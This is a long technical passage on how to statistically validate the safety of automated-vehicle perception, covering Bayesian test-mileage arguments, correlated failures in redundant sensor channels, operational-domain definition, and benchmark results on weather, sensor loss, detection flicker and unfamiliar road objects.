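The rule of three takes no account of how the car was built. Engineers usually have some knowledge of this, and Bayesian statistics lets them include it as a prior, a statement of how probable each failure rate is before the test. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. When the test produces few or no failures, the invented detail can determine the result.

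Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that this car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favorable to the safety claim. For a test without deaths, that prior places the remaining 10 percent of probability on a fatality rate just above the acceptable limit, because death-free miles are weaker evidence against a car that narrowly exceeds the limit than against a more dangerous one.

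The calculation is short. Call the prior confidence θ, the very low rate that the engineers aimed for ε, and the highest acceptable rate *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are at least

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((*p* − ε)*n*).

A confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. With θ = 0.9 the odds start at 9 to 1, so the clean miles only have to raise them by a factor of 2.1. For Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, that takes 69 million miles instead of the 275 million required by the rule of three. With θ = 0.1 the odds start at 1 to 9, and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

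If the assessor's only belief is about ε, the method also can't justify a claim better than ε, however many miles are driven. Once deaths have occurred, it can require far more driving than the classical calculation. In an example with 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires 5 billion miles, while Zhao and colleagues get 79 billion.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the gain from prior confidence as roughly tenfold. With no prior knowledge, *n* hours without failure give only about even odds of another *n*. An assessor who was already 95 percent confident that the system has no faults can expect about 10*n* more. They combine this with bootstrapping, in which a small fleet needs assurance only for its first year. If the fleet will drive 100,000 hours that year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, and the first year's record then supports a larger fleet in the second. Philip Koopman,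 an automated-vehicle safety specialist, has criticized bootstrapping that rests on accumulated miles alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when the initial confidence is justified separately, though early users still bear more risk than later ones.

The argument then depends on how the 90 or 95 percent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. For an aircraft's flight control software, engineers have a specification, a design review and decades of such history to draw on, but a perception network has no complete specification and no design that a reviewer can follow. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect the confidence to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. But like the emergency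 brake discussed earlier, such a subsystem justifies confidence only about the accidents it can prevent.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They find no standard method for turning expert knowledge or experience with an earlier car into a prior, and they recommend a flat prior until such a method exists. A flat prior gives almost exactly the rule-of-three distance, so it saves almost no test driving.

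### Why perception is harder than the formula suggests

A camera that takes 20 frames a second produces 72,000 an hour, so it might seem that a fleet could collect a billion trials in a few months. But successive frames show nearly the same thing. If a broken-down truck is in view for ten seconds, the camera records it 200 times, and a network that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. When *m* trials have a correlation ρ with one another, they carry as much information about the failure rate as

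*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For 200 frames with a correlation of 0.9, that comes to 1.1. The ten seconds therefore amount to one encounter with one truck. Miles can be correlated too, for instance when a test fleet drives the same commuter route every day.

Many single-frame errors are also harmless, such as missing an object in one frame out of 60. Weast (2020), in the Intel paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, would count only failures that could lead to a crash. These are much rarer than single-frame errors, so measuring their rate would again require long test distances.

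The amount of testing needed also depends on how many kinds of scene cause unsafe surprises. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet one such surprise per million miles. The first car's surprises come from 100 kinds of scene, each of which turns up once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the developers see each kind about ten times and can fix nearly all of them. The second car's surprises come from 100,000 kinds, each of which turns up once in 100 billion miles. The developers again see about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but almost all are of different kinds, and together they cover only 1 percent of the kinds that exist. After the developers fix them all, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

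The second car's risk has a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of it lies in scenes that are individually very rare. The rule of three still works for this car because it concerns the total failure rate, however many kinds of scene contribute. But the cycle of driving, failing and fixing stops working, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls it simplistic for this reason. A developer could measure the second car's failure rate quite accurately and still have no practical way to lower it by testing.

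Developers can partly check from data which of the two cars a real one resembles. A rule due to the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing states that the chance of the next surprise being of a new kind is about equal to the share of past surprises whose kind has occurred only once. That share is close to zero for the first car and about 99 percent for the second. To apply the rule, someone has to decide when two surprises are of the same kind. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflections of red lights. Children, raincoats and reflections are all common, but this combination may not appear in any recording.

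*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the long tail to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the huge number of variables that describe a driving scene. Abrecht and colleagues add that a person might not notice what makes a case rare, since it may be an unusual combination of pixels in one patch of an image. They also point out that rare cases aren't always difficult, and a network may handle many unseen scenes correctly. A count of unseen scenes therefore overstates the danger, but nobody knows by how much without testing them.

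Software updates cause a different problem, because test miles are direct evidence only about the version that drove them. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of that evidence carries over. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles it needed, given the prior confidence in it, and the developers then retrain the network to make version B. If they are certain that B is no worse than A, they need no further driving. If they are 99 percent sure, they need another 19 million miles. If they are 80 percent sure, they need about 170 million, which is more than version A needed.

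That seemingly absurd last figure results from a difference in starting beliefs. Testing of version A started from a 90 percent belief that it was extremely safe, whereas testing of version B starts only from the belief that it is probably no worse than A. The same figures apply when the software stays the same and the car moves to a new city, so extending the ODD also requires more test miles. A developer who retrains a network every few weeks would have to be nearly certain each time that nothing had become worse, which is difficult because training adjusts all the network's weights together.

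### Splitting the claim into parts

ISO 21448 uses the rule-of-three formula to set a test distance for automatic emergency braking. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its example uses only 67 percent confidence, which reduces the 3 in the rule to 1.1. They also cite a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much road testing as a current Level 2 system, although the same calculation would give a Level 3 distance too long to drive. Other evidence has to make up the difference. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten the test and found that all had gaps or other serious weaknesses and that none could completely replace road driving.

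One way to shorten the test is to estimate separately how often an error occurs and how often it causes harm. When a car brakes for an object that isn't there, it causes a collision only if another vehicle is close behind and its driver fails to react. Suppose a vehicle is close behind in one case out of ten, and one in ten of those drivers hits the car. False braking can then be 100 times as frequent as the collisions the standard would tolerate, and the test can be 100 times shorter. But both fractions have to be right, and developers often take them from traffic statistics without giving a margin of error. The fractions can also change with the system, because a car that keeps longer gaps or drives more slowly than people do will have different traffic behind it.

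A second way is to consider separately how often a situation occurs and how often the car makes an error in it. Suppose a car encounters a stopped truck once in 10,000 miles, and the developers want missed trucks to cause at most one crash in 100 million miles. The car may then miss at most one stopped truck in 10,000, and by the rule of three it has to detect 30,000 in a row to show this.

Meeting 30,000 trucks at one per 10,000 miles takes 300 million miles, the same distance the undivided claim would have required. Dividing the claim reduces the driving only if the trucks come from elsewhere, such as a test track, a simulator or recordings from an older fleet. Betschinske and colleagues consider old recordings promising, but the developer has to show that the recordings resemble what the new car will meet, and the researchers know of no established way to do so. On a track, 30,000 approaches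 to the same truck would again count as far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. The division also works only for triggers that someone has listed, and when the distribution of triggers has a heavy tail, most of the risk comes from unlisted ones.

Developers can also send test cars where failures are likely and weight the results to correct for this. If a fleet meets fog ten times as often as an ordinary driver would, each failure in fog counts as a tenth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, is common in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had applied it to road tests, where the correction would need reliable estimates of how often ordinary drivers meet every condition that affects the network.

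Others try to cover the ODD systematically. Suppose engineers describe it with ten features, such as rain, light and road type, and give each feature five values. That makes nearly 10 million combinations, too many to test, so they cover the 1,125 pairs of values from different features instead. To show that the network fails less than once in 1,000 scenes for each pair, they need 3,000 scenes per pair without a failure. Each scene covers 45 pairs, so a well-designed set of 75,000 scenes could be enough.

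That much testing is feasible, but the estimate assumes that no failure requires three or more features to coincide, as they do in the example of the child in the raincoat. It also assumes that the network responds similarly to scenes with the same label, so that 3,000 samples of "rain at dusk" can represent all the others.

### Two channels instead of one

Redundancy promises a much bigger saving. Call every occasion on which the car must perceive something to avoid a crash a demand, and suppose that a car has two perception channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together with probability

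0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or once in 100 million demands. To test that directly, engineers would need 300 million clean demands. To test each channel separately, they need 30,000.

Mobileye argues for building one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only lidar and radar, because each can produce a complete local model and the company can validate each against a much lower target than the whole system. Weast, whose employer owned Mobileye at the time, wants 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures. If each subsystem achieves 10,000 hours, he multiplies the two and gets 100 million. He estimates that a fleet of 100 cars could prove the 10,000 hours in a few months.

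But now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures come from scenes that defeat both. These alone make the channels fail together in

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

of all demands, or once in a million. The car is a hundred times worse than the multiplication suggested, even though 99 percent of each channel's failures have nothing to do with the other. Further improvements to the independent 99 percent would make almost no difference.

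There are good reasons to expect such scenes. In 1989 the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, extending a model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, analyzed programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ_A be the chance that a program built by method A fails on a given input, and θ_B the same for method B. Even if the two programs have nothing else in common, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is

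P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the average failure rates and the last term, the covariance, measures how far the same inputs are hard for both. Multiplying the rates is correct only if the covariance is zero. In the example above it is about one in a million, a hundred times the product.

The covariance can also be negative, in which case two channels do better than they would if their failures were independent. This possibility favors Mobileye's choice of different kinds of sensor over two camera networks. Darkness impairs a camera but has little effect on lidar. However, heavy spray degrades both, and a dark piece of tire on the road is hard for both to detect because it has little contrast in a camera image and returns few lidar echoes. If the same people decided which objects to label for both networks, both may also have learned to ignore the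 same things.

Engineers could try to measure the overlap. For the joint rate to be about one in 100 million, scenes that make both channels fail must cause no more than about one in 10,000 of a channel's failures. By the rule of three, engineers would have to collect 30,000 failures of one channel and find that the other had worked every time. At one failure per 10,000 demands, that takes 300 million demands, the same number as a direct test of the whole car. Testing the channels separately therefore reduces the number of demands only if engineers assume that the channels fail independently.

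Betschinske and colleagues describe an intermediate approach by Mario Berk and colleagues, who calculate requirements for individual sensors in two ways. The binomial model treats the sensors' errors as independent, and the beta-binomial model adds a correlation between them. A correlation of just 0.01 reproduces the example above, with one joint failure per million demands. The second model is more realistic, but its users still have to supply a value for the correlation.

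Redundancy might be enough for driverless freight trains. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) analyzed an obstacle detection design for these trains that has three subsystems with two channels each. The train falls back to a safe state unless all three subsystems agree. They calculate less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours at speeds up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone. Their calculation also assumes that the channels are independent, and unlike these trains, a car on a motorway can't stop every time its sensors disagree.

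### Estimating errors from disagreement

Labeling ground truth for millions of miles is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do without it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* cites a proposal by Fridman and colleagues to run two different autopilots in one car and record when they disagree. If they give different answers about the same object, at least one is wrong. This method finds difficult scenes without the expense of labeling, but it doesn't show which autopilot was wrong or how often.

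With three channels, the error rates themselves can be worked out. If errors are rare and independent, two channels disagree about as often as the sum of their error rates. Suppose A and B disagree on 5 scenes in 10,000, A and C on 6, and B and C on 7. Then A's error rate is

(5 + 6 − 7) / 2 = 2 in 10,000,

and the same calculation gives 3 for B and 4 for C. Medical statisticians use the same reasoning to assess diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists.

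If all three channels also misread one additional scene in 10,000 in the same way, the true error rates rise to 3, 4 and 5. The disagreements stay at 5, 6 and 7 because the channels agree on that scene, so the estimates don't change. Disagreement can therefore measure the errors that redundancy protects against, but it misses the ones that would get through. An analyst can include shared errors in the model, but these three numbers are too few to estimate them, so their rate becomes another assumption. A modest sample with ground truth, concentrated on scenes where all the channels agree, would help to check that assumption, although rare shared errors would need a large sample.

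### Whose operational domain?

All of these calculations assume that the test scenes are a fair sample of the ODD. But manufacturers describe the ODD in words, while the network receives only pixels. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that a test plan based on the human description will therefore give false confidence. They give the example of street art on a building, which a well-known detection network labeled as a bus. No ODD would list murals as a condition, because they don't confuse human drivers. Conversely, fog or rain may affect a network less than it affects a person.

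This especially undermines the idea of coverage. Suppose a network performs well in "dry daylight" except when a low sun lights up a pale trailer, which happens in one scene in 50,000. A tester who samples 3,000 dry daylight scenes will probably see no failure and will mark the category as covered. The resulting bound of one failure in 1,000 scenes is correct as an average, but a driver who commutes towards the sunrise will meet the failing scene far more often than average.

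Ryan and McDermid propose probing the network to find out where it works, then building monitors and other protections around the gaps. They say they don't know how feasible this is. Whatever the network responds to has to be translated into conditions a safety engineer can use, which is difficult, and those conditions may change each time the network is retrained. Peleska and colleagues take a step toward this by analyzing a network's layers and dividing all possible images into classes according to how the network processes them. They then run statistical tests across these classes instead of across categories such as rain and dusk. This gives an error estimate, with a confidence limit, that accounts for the network's structure.

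Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded data instead of having experts write it down first. Each recorded condition is a point in a space whose axes are measured quantities, such as speed or visibility. Around each point the method places a smooth bump that has a height of 1 at the center and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition *x*, it combines the heights α₁, α₂ and so on into one score:

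α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × …

If two recorded points are close enough to contribute 0.5 and 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, which the method sets using held-out recordings. If engineers know that a condition lies outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until that condition's score is low enough.

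The resulting domain can have an irregular shape. For example, it can include high speed and heavy rain separately but exclude the combination if no recording contains both. A written list of ranges easily misses such interactions. The calculation is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same boundary. Christensen and colleagues avoid using a neural network to draw the boundary because that network would need its own assurance.

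They tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation problem, not on driving. Applied to a car's cameras, it would answer only part of Ryan and McDermid's objection. People still choose the axes, and the boundary can't depend on the angle of the sun or the color of the trailer ahead if nobody records them. The recordings also show only which conditions the car has driven in. To find out where its perception was correct, engineers have to compare the network's output with ground truth under each condition.

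## Experiments on perception networks: how they fail and how suddenly

Researchers usually compare a network with ground truth by running it on recorded drives in which people have labeled the objects. They can then change one thing at a time, for example by adding fog to the images or deleting the lidar data, and measure how much worse the network does. These experiments can show what makes a network fail and which of two networks is weaker, but they can't give a failure rate for real roads, because the researchers choose how much fog to add and how often.

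### Average precision

Most of these experiments report average precision. Suppose a recording contains four trucks, and a network reports, in order of confidence, a real truck, a ghost, a real truck and another real truck. It never reports the fourth one. To calculate the score, go down the list and, at each real truck, note what share of the reports so far was correct. That gives 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the missed truck counts as zero:

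(1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.60, or 60 on a scale of 0 to 100.

A detection counts as correct only if its box is close enough to the labeled one. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precision scores for several classes, such as cars, pedestrians and bicycles.

Average precision does not depend on the order of the frames. Suppose two networks each detect a stopped car in 86 of 100 frames, but one misses it about every seventh frame and the other misses it 14 times in a row. If their confidence scores are otherwise the same, so is their average precision. In a stopped-car scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The vehicle would therefore crash with the second network, while with the first the tracker would never lose the car.

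### Weather and lost sensors

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, simulated five kinds of weather and lighting, each at five levels of severity, on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. One of the networks they tested, BEVFusion, merges camera and lidar data into a single map seen from above. Its mAP on the unaltered recordings was 66.9.

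| Simulated condition | Mildest level | Middle level | Harshest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 63.7 | 62.7 | 62.1 |
| Sun glare | 65.2 | 61.4 | 56.3 |
| Fog | 65.6 | 62.0 | 50.0 |
| Rain | 65.5 | 57.4 | 37.4 |
| Snow | 59.4 | 28.1 | 0.5 |

Night does little harm because the simulation darkens the camera images but leaves the lidar data unchanged. Snow obscures the images and also removes some lidar points, shifts others and adds false ones.

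The mAP appears to drop abruptly in snow, but the steepness depends partly on how the experimenters spaced the snow levels, which are settings in a program and don't correspond to measured amounts of snowfall. Averaging can also make failures look more gradual than they are. If a thousand objects each drop out of the local model abruptly, but at different snow levels, the mAP declines smoothly.

Fusion can help because one sensor can make up for another. In clear conditions, BEVFusion scored 66.9, while CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, scored 56.3. At the fourth level of snow, however, BEVFusion scored 7.0 and CenterPoint 11.9, apparently because the corrupted images lowered BEVFusion's score.

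A fused network can depend unevenly on its inputs, as the loss of a whole sensor shows. The table compares BEVFusion with a version that Zhang and colleagues modified to cope with sensor loss, and with MEFormer, an earlier network designed for the same purpose.

| Input | BEVFusion | Modified BEVFusion | MEFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 | 68.3 | 70.5 |
| All cameras lost | 56.2 | 63.6 | 62.1 |
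| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 46.9 | 54.3 |
| Lidar lost | 0.0 | 32.8 | 41.0 |

Without lidar, the standard BEVFusion detected nothing useful even though its cameras were working. A camera-only network in the same study scored 32.6, so the images contained enough information for a better result. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure when they kept only the lidar points within 45 degrees of straight ahead. BEVFusion's mAP fell by 89 percent, to 7.9, while a version trained on cameras alone scored 35.6. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that corrupted lidar reduced accuracy far more than corrupted cameras did in every fusion model tested.

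The cause seems to be training. Lidar gives precise distances, so a network that always has lidar during training learns to rely on it and makes little use of the images. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar data from a quarter of their training examples, their modified network scored 32.8 without lidar, compared with 5.2 for the same design trained with lidar in every example. A developer can therefore prevent much of this collapse, but only for failures included in training. A complete loss of lidar is also the easiest failure for a car to notice. It is harder to notice that a working lidar is returning too few points or false ones.

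Newer fusion networks do better on average. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an mAP of 74.9 on clean data and 68.5 across 20 kinds of corruption, a loss of less than a tenth. This supports the view that better fusion removes many errors. Compared with a rival network, MambaFusion did worst in snow, which degrades both sensors at once but has little weight in an average over 20 conditions.

Xie and colleagues also tested 30 camera-based models on 866,736 altered images with eight kinds of corruption. They used the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. DETR3D, a fairly simple network, kept 93 percent of its normal score in fog, 66 percent in the dark and 45 percent in snow. A small version of BEVerse had a higher normal score but kept only 13 percent of it in the dark and 14 percent in snow. Across all the models, those with better normal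 scores generally also scored better on the altered images, but they didn't reliably keep a larger share of their normal scores.

Making the network larger had mixed effects. A camera network called BEVDet kept 29 percent of its score in the dark whether its image-processing part had 50 layers or 101. In snow, the larger version kept 21 percent and the smaller one 17 percent. Using a longer history of frames helped another network, SOLOFusion, with motion blur and darkness, but made it more sensitive to lost frames. A gain in one condition often didn't carry over to another, which matters more than the exact scores because these networks are several years old.

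### Simulated and real weather

Researchers simulate bad weather because real recordings of it are scarce. *FogDrive* (2026) lists the main collections. One dataset of snowy drives has 7,000 frames, and ACDC has 4,006 images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, about 1,000 of them in fog. Even if a network handled 1,000 independent foggy scenes without a failure, the rule of three would support only the claim that it fails in at most about one scene in 333.

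Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked whether performance in simulated weather predicts performance in real weather in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They took networks that label every pixel of a street scene, tested each on artificially altered images and on the real images in ACDC, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated score predicts the real one perfectly, and 0 would mean that it is no help.

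| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost on the lens | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. That may be fair for choosing between networks, but it is hard to accept for fog, since simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Changing the brightness of a daytime photograph is also a crude imitation of night, because it leaves out headlights and their reflections. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the same networks do well in both tests. All of them could still lose twice as much performance in real fog as in simulated fog.

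The few tests on real weather suggest that the problem isn't an artifact of simulation. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), lidar detectors trained only on clear-weather data performed very poorly on real snowy drives. Adding some of the real snow recordings to the training data greatly improved detection of every class of object. The result fits the account of brittleness given earlier, though snow may not explain the whole gap, because the snowy drives came from a different car and place than the clear ones.

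### Flicker and longer dropouts

A tracker bridges short gaps, so a failure in a single frame may not matter much. How much a tracker can repair depends on how long the gaps are and what else changes from frame to frame.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, measured stability directly. For each labeled object in two consecutive frames, they compare the network's confidence and its estimates of position, size and heading, after correcting for the object's real movement. They then combine the four comparisons into a stability index:

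stability = confidence × (position + size + heading) / 3,

where each term is 1 if nothing changed. On 40,077 frames from Waymo's public dataset, eleven detectors scored between 80.5 and 84.9 out of 100 for vehicles, and between 62.0 and 74.7 for pedestrians.

Wang and colleagues report no evident correlation between stability and accuracy, but their figures for vehicles give a correlation of about 0.83 across the eleven detectors. An individual detector's accuracy can still be a poor guide to its stability. TransFusion was the most accurate detector for vehicles, but it was less stable than several less accurate ones. It was also the only detector in the comparison that added camera images to lidar. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images help it find objects but make their exact positions less certain. One network is not enough to show how fusion affects stability in general.

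Giving a network four frames of lidar data instead of one raised stability only slightly, from 80.5 to 81.7 for CenterPoint and from 85.2 to 87.5 for another detector. Training CenterPoint to make consistent predictions for the same object raised its stability more, to 86.0. However, a network that always placed a truck two metres too far to the right would be wrong but have a perfectly stable position. The index is also an average over pairs of frames, so, like average precision, it can't distinguish one long dropout from many short ones.

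*Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) gives an example of dropouts involving a pedestrian who walks beside the road and is partly hidden at times by plants. A single-frame network loses the pedestrian in two of five frames and detects them in between. A network that also uses past frames still loses the pedestrian once, and an added correction step removes the flicker in that sequence.

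The class a network assigns can also change from frame to frame. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested networks that label every pixel of video from a drone. Between one sampled frame and the next, the label changed for 16 to 29 percent of pixels. The drone's own movement caused some of these changes, but correcting for it in five scenes lowered one network's rate only from 30 to 26 percent. These rates are not an estimate for driving, because a car's camera sees different scenes and many of the changes may have been at the edges of objects.

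Trackers handle isolated misses well. But because successive frames are alike, misses tend to come in runs, as *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) pointed out. If a network missed 10 percent of frames independently, it would miss nine in a row about once in a billion tries. But when one cause lasts half a second, nine misses in a row at 20 frames per second are to be expected.

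A tracker could wait longer before it drops an object, but then it would also keep objects that have gone. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, bridges at most two consecutive misses. Its developers tried five and eight, and accuracy fell because outdated boxes stayed in the picture. At 20 detections per second, two misses last a tenth of a second. In the simulated highway driving of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), emergency braking came late when the vehicle ahead was missing for more than 0.4 seconds. A car's tracker can do better than *Albireo* by using speed and past positions, but it faces the same trade-off between losing objects that are still there and keeping ones that have gone.

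Reports of stability would be better if they included the length of the longest dropout. *Following the Flow* (2026), a study of small-object detection, reports the longest run of misses for each object as a share of the time the object is present. For a car, seconds would be more useful than shares, because a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres during a one-second dropout, however long the object has been in view.

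### Approaching a stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, examined how confidence changes as a car gets closer to an object. They ran five camera networks on a simulated drive towards a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), a speed at which the car needs 25.55 metres to stop. To pass, the networks' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within that distance of the sign, and then stay at least that high. The first set of tests had 972 combinations of weather, sun position and objects blocking the sign, and the second had 1,056, with harsher weather and altered signs.

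In clear weather with no obstructions, confidence rose steadily and passed 0.75 in good time. Many other scenarios also went well. Fog and low light harmed detection most, and obstructions delayed it further. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, average confidence was still close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. In rain at night with the same ambulance, it rose to 0.68, dropped to 0.55 over the next three metres and then rose again.

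The most abrupt changes occurred with tampered signs. In bright, clear weather, a car approached a sign with altered contrast, texture and color, and nothing in the scene changed except the distance. The networks' average confidence held at about 0.65 until the car was 34.55 metres away, then fell to about 0.15 over the next three metres, which takes less than a quarter of a second at that speed. It later rose to about 0.70, fell to 0.42 and became reliably high only about eight metres from the sign.

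Part of this abruptness comes from the scoring. Vassilev and colleagues counted any network's confidence below 0.20 as zero, so a small decline to below that threshold causes a larger drop in the average. But a real detector also has a threshold, so its output jumps in the same way.

A repeat of the test used a real car and a person standing partly in front of a real sign. At about 10 mph, the networks' average confidence in the sign was above 0.75 from 28 metres to roughly 12 metres. It then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered by 7 metres. At 25 mph, confidence was almost zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres.

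In that last test, none of the five networks detected a sign. Their outputs also agreed during the sharp drop with the altered sign, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed the error. Shared failures like this make redundancy hard to count on, though this one isn't surprising, since all five networks were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs.

The experiment is a hard test in some ways, because the networks were general-purpose ones not trained specifically on driving scenes, and they judged each image separately, with no tracker, lidar or map. A production car would probably do better, and a map might contain the stop sign, although not a temporary one at roadworks or on a school bus. Vassilev and colleagues chose the published cases to illustrate failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often failures happen. The cases do show that getting closer to an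 object doesn't always make a network more certain of it.

### Objects absent from training

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Debris can be almost anything, so no training set can contain all of it. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes earlier benchmarks for such objects. LostAndFound includes nine kinds of object that don't occur in its training images, RoadAnomaly collects unusual dangers such as animals and unfamiliar vehicles, and Fishyscapes combines real scenes with synthetic ones. All three use camera images.

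In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) made a benchmark for lidar. They recorded 70 drives past objects that they had checked against the training data, including buckets, chairs and surfboards. In two drives the objects were already on a public road, and in the rest the team placed them there. They then tried five methods of finding the points that belong to something unfamiliar, using a network that performs well on ordinary road scenes.

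The results were poor, with a best average precision of 5.2 percent. That is still far better than chance. *ReinSeg* (2026) counts only 87,499 points on unfamiliar objects among the 194 million in the benchmark's validation set, so a random ranking would score about 0.05 percent. The most sensitive method found 26 percent of the unfamiliar objects, but its other scores imply about 90 false objects for every real one, which is too many for a car to brake for. The method with the best balance found 17 percent of the objects, with about 12 false ones for each.

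The test behind these figures measures whether the network recognizes an object as unfamiliar, which is more than a car needs to avoid it. Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair on the road that the network confidently labeled as a vehicle. The label is wrong, but a car that brakes for vehicles would brake for the chair. The network often mislabeled large objects as vehicles or pedestrians. Labeling a low box as road surface would be more dangerous, but the overall score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

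The test is easy in other respects. It covers only objects within 50 metres that return at least five lidar points, and the team drove no faster than 50 km/h. A car travelling at 130 km/h needs to perceive an obstacle 127 metres away. Most of the objects were less than a metre high and returned fewer than 50 points on average, and the number of points falls quickly with distance.

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a newer method that has much higher average precision than the original five and runs fast enough to use while driving, although it does worse with a lidar that has fewer beams. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026) adds artificial shapes to ordinary scans so that the network can train on objects that belong to no class. Whether this training prepares a network for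 a mattress or a fallen ladder has to be tested, and a test with one object shows only how the network handles that object.

### Children and adults

A network trained on many pedestrians can still detect some groups of them less well than others. Suppose it finds 90 percent of adults but only 60 percent of children, and one in twenty labeled pedestrians is a child. Its overall detection rate is 88.5 percent, almost the rate for adults. To notice the difference, someone has to label the pedestrians by age and score the groups separately.

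Children's smaller size is a reason to expect such a gap. Wang and colleagues found that detections become more stable as an object returns more lidar points, up to about 125 points. A child 1.2 metres tall has a little under half the visible area of a 1.75-metre adult with the same proportions, so at the same distance the child returns a little under half as many points. Since the number of points falls with the square of the distance, a child at 40 metres returns about as many as an adult at 58. Judging by the number of points alone, a car approaching at 50 km/h would get equally good lidar data about the child 18 metres, or about 1.3 seconds, later than about the adult. Cameras have a similar disadvantage, because the child covers fewer pixels.

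Size is only one possible cause of the gap. If children are rarer in the training data, or move and dress differently from the adults in it, the gap could be wider than calculated here, and better sensors would close only part of it.

### Vision-language models

Larger models might avoid some of these errors because they have broader knowledge. Vision-language models learn from text as well as images and can answer questions about a scene. Such a model might recognize a fallen ladder from written descriptions even if it has seen few pictures of one on a road. Cummings considered this kind of top-down reasoning out of reach for machine learning.

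Vision-language models' answers are harder to score than bounding boxes. A model that answers "slow down and watch for pedestrians" when asked what a car should do at a junction will usually be right, whatever the image shows. Factual questions can have the same problem. If the traffic light is green in 80 percent of the test images, a model that always answers "green" scores 80 percent. The simplest check is to repeat the questions with the image blanked out or swapped for another. If the score hardly changes, the test is measuring the model's ability to guess. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) makes a less drastic change, giving driving models camera images with three levels of simulated snow, rain and fog, along with lidar data altered to match the rain and fog.

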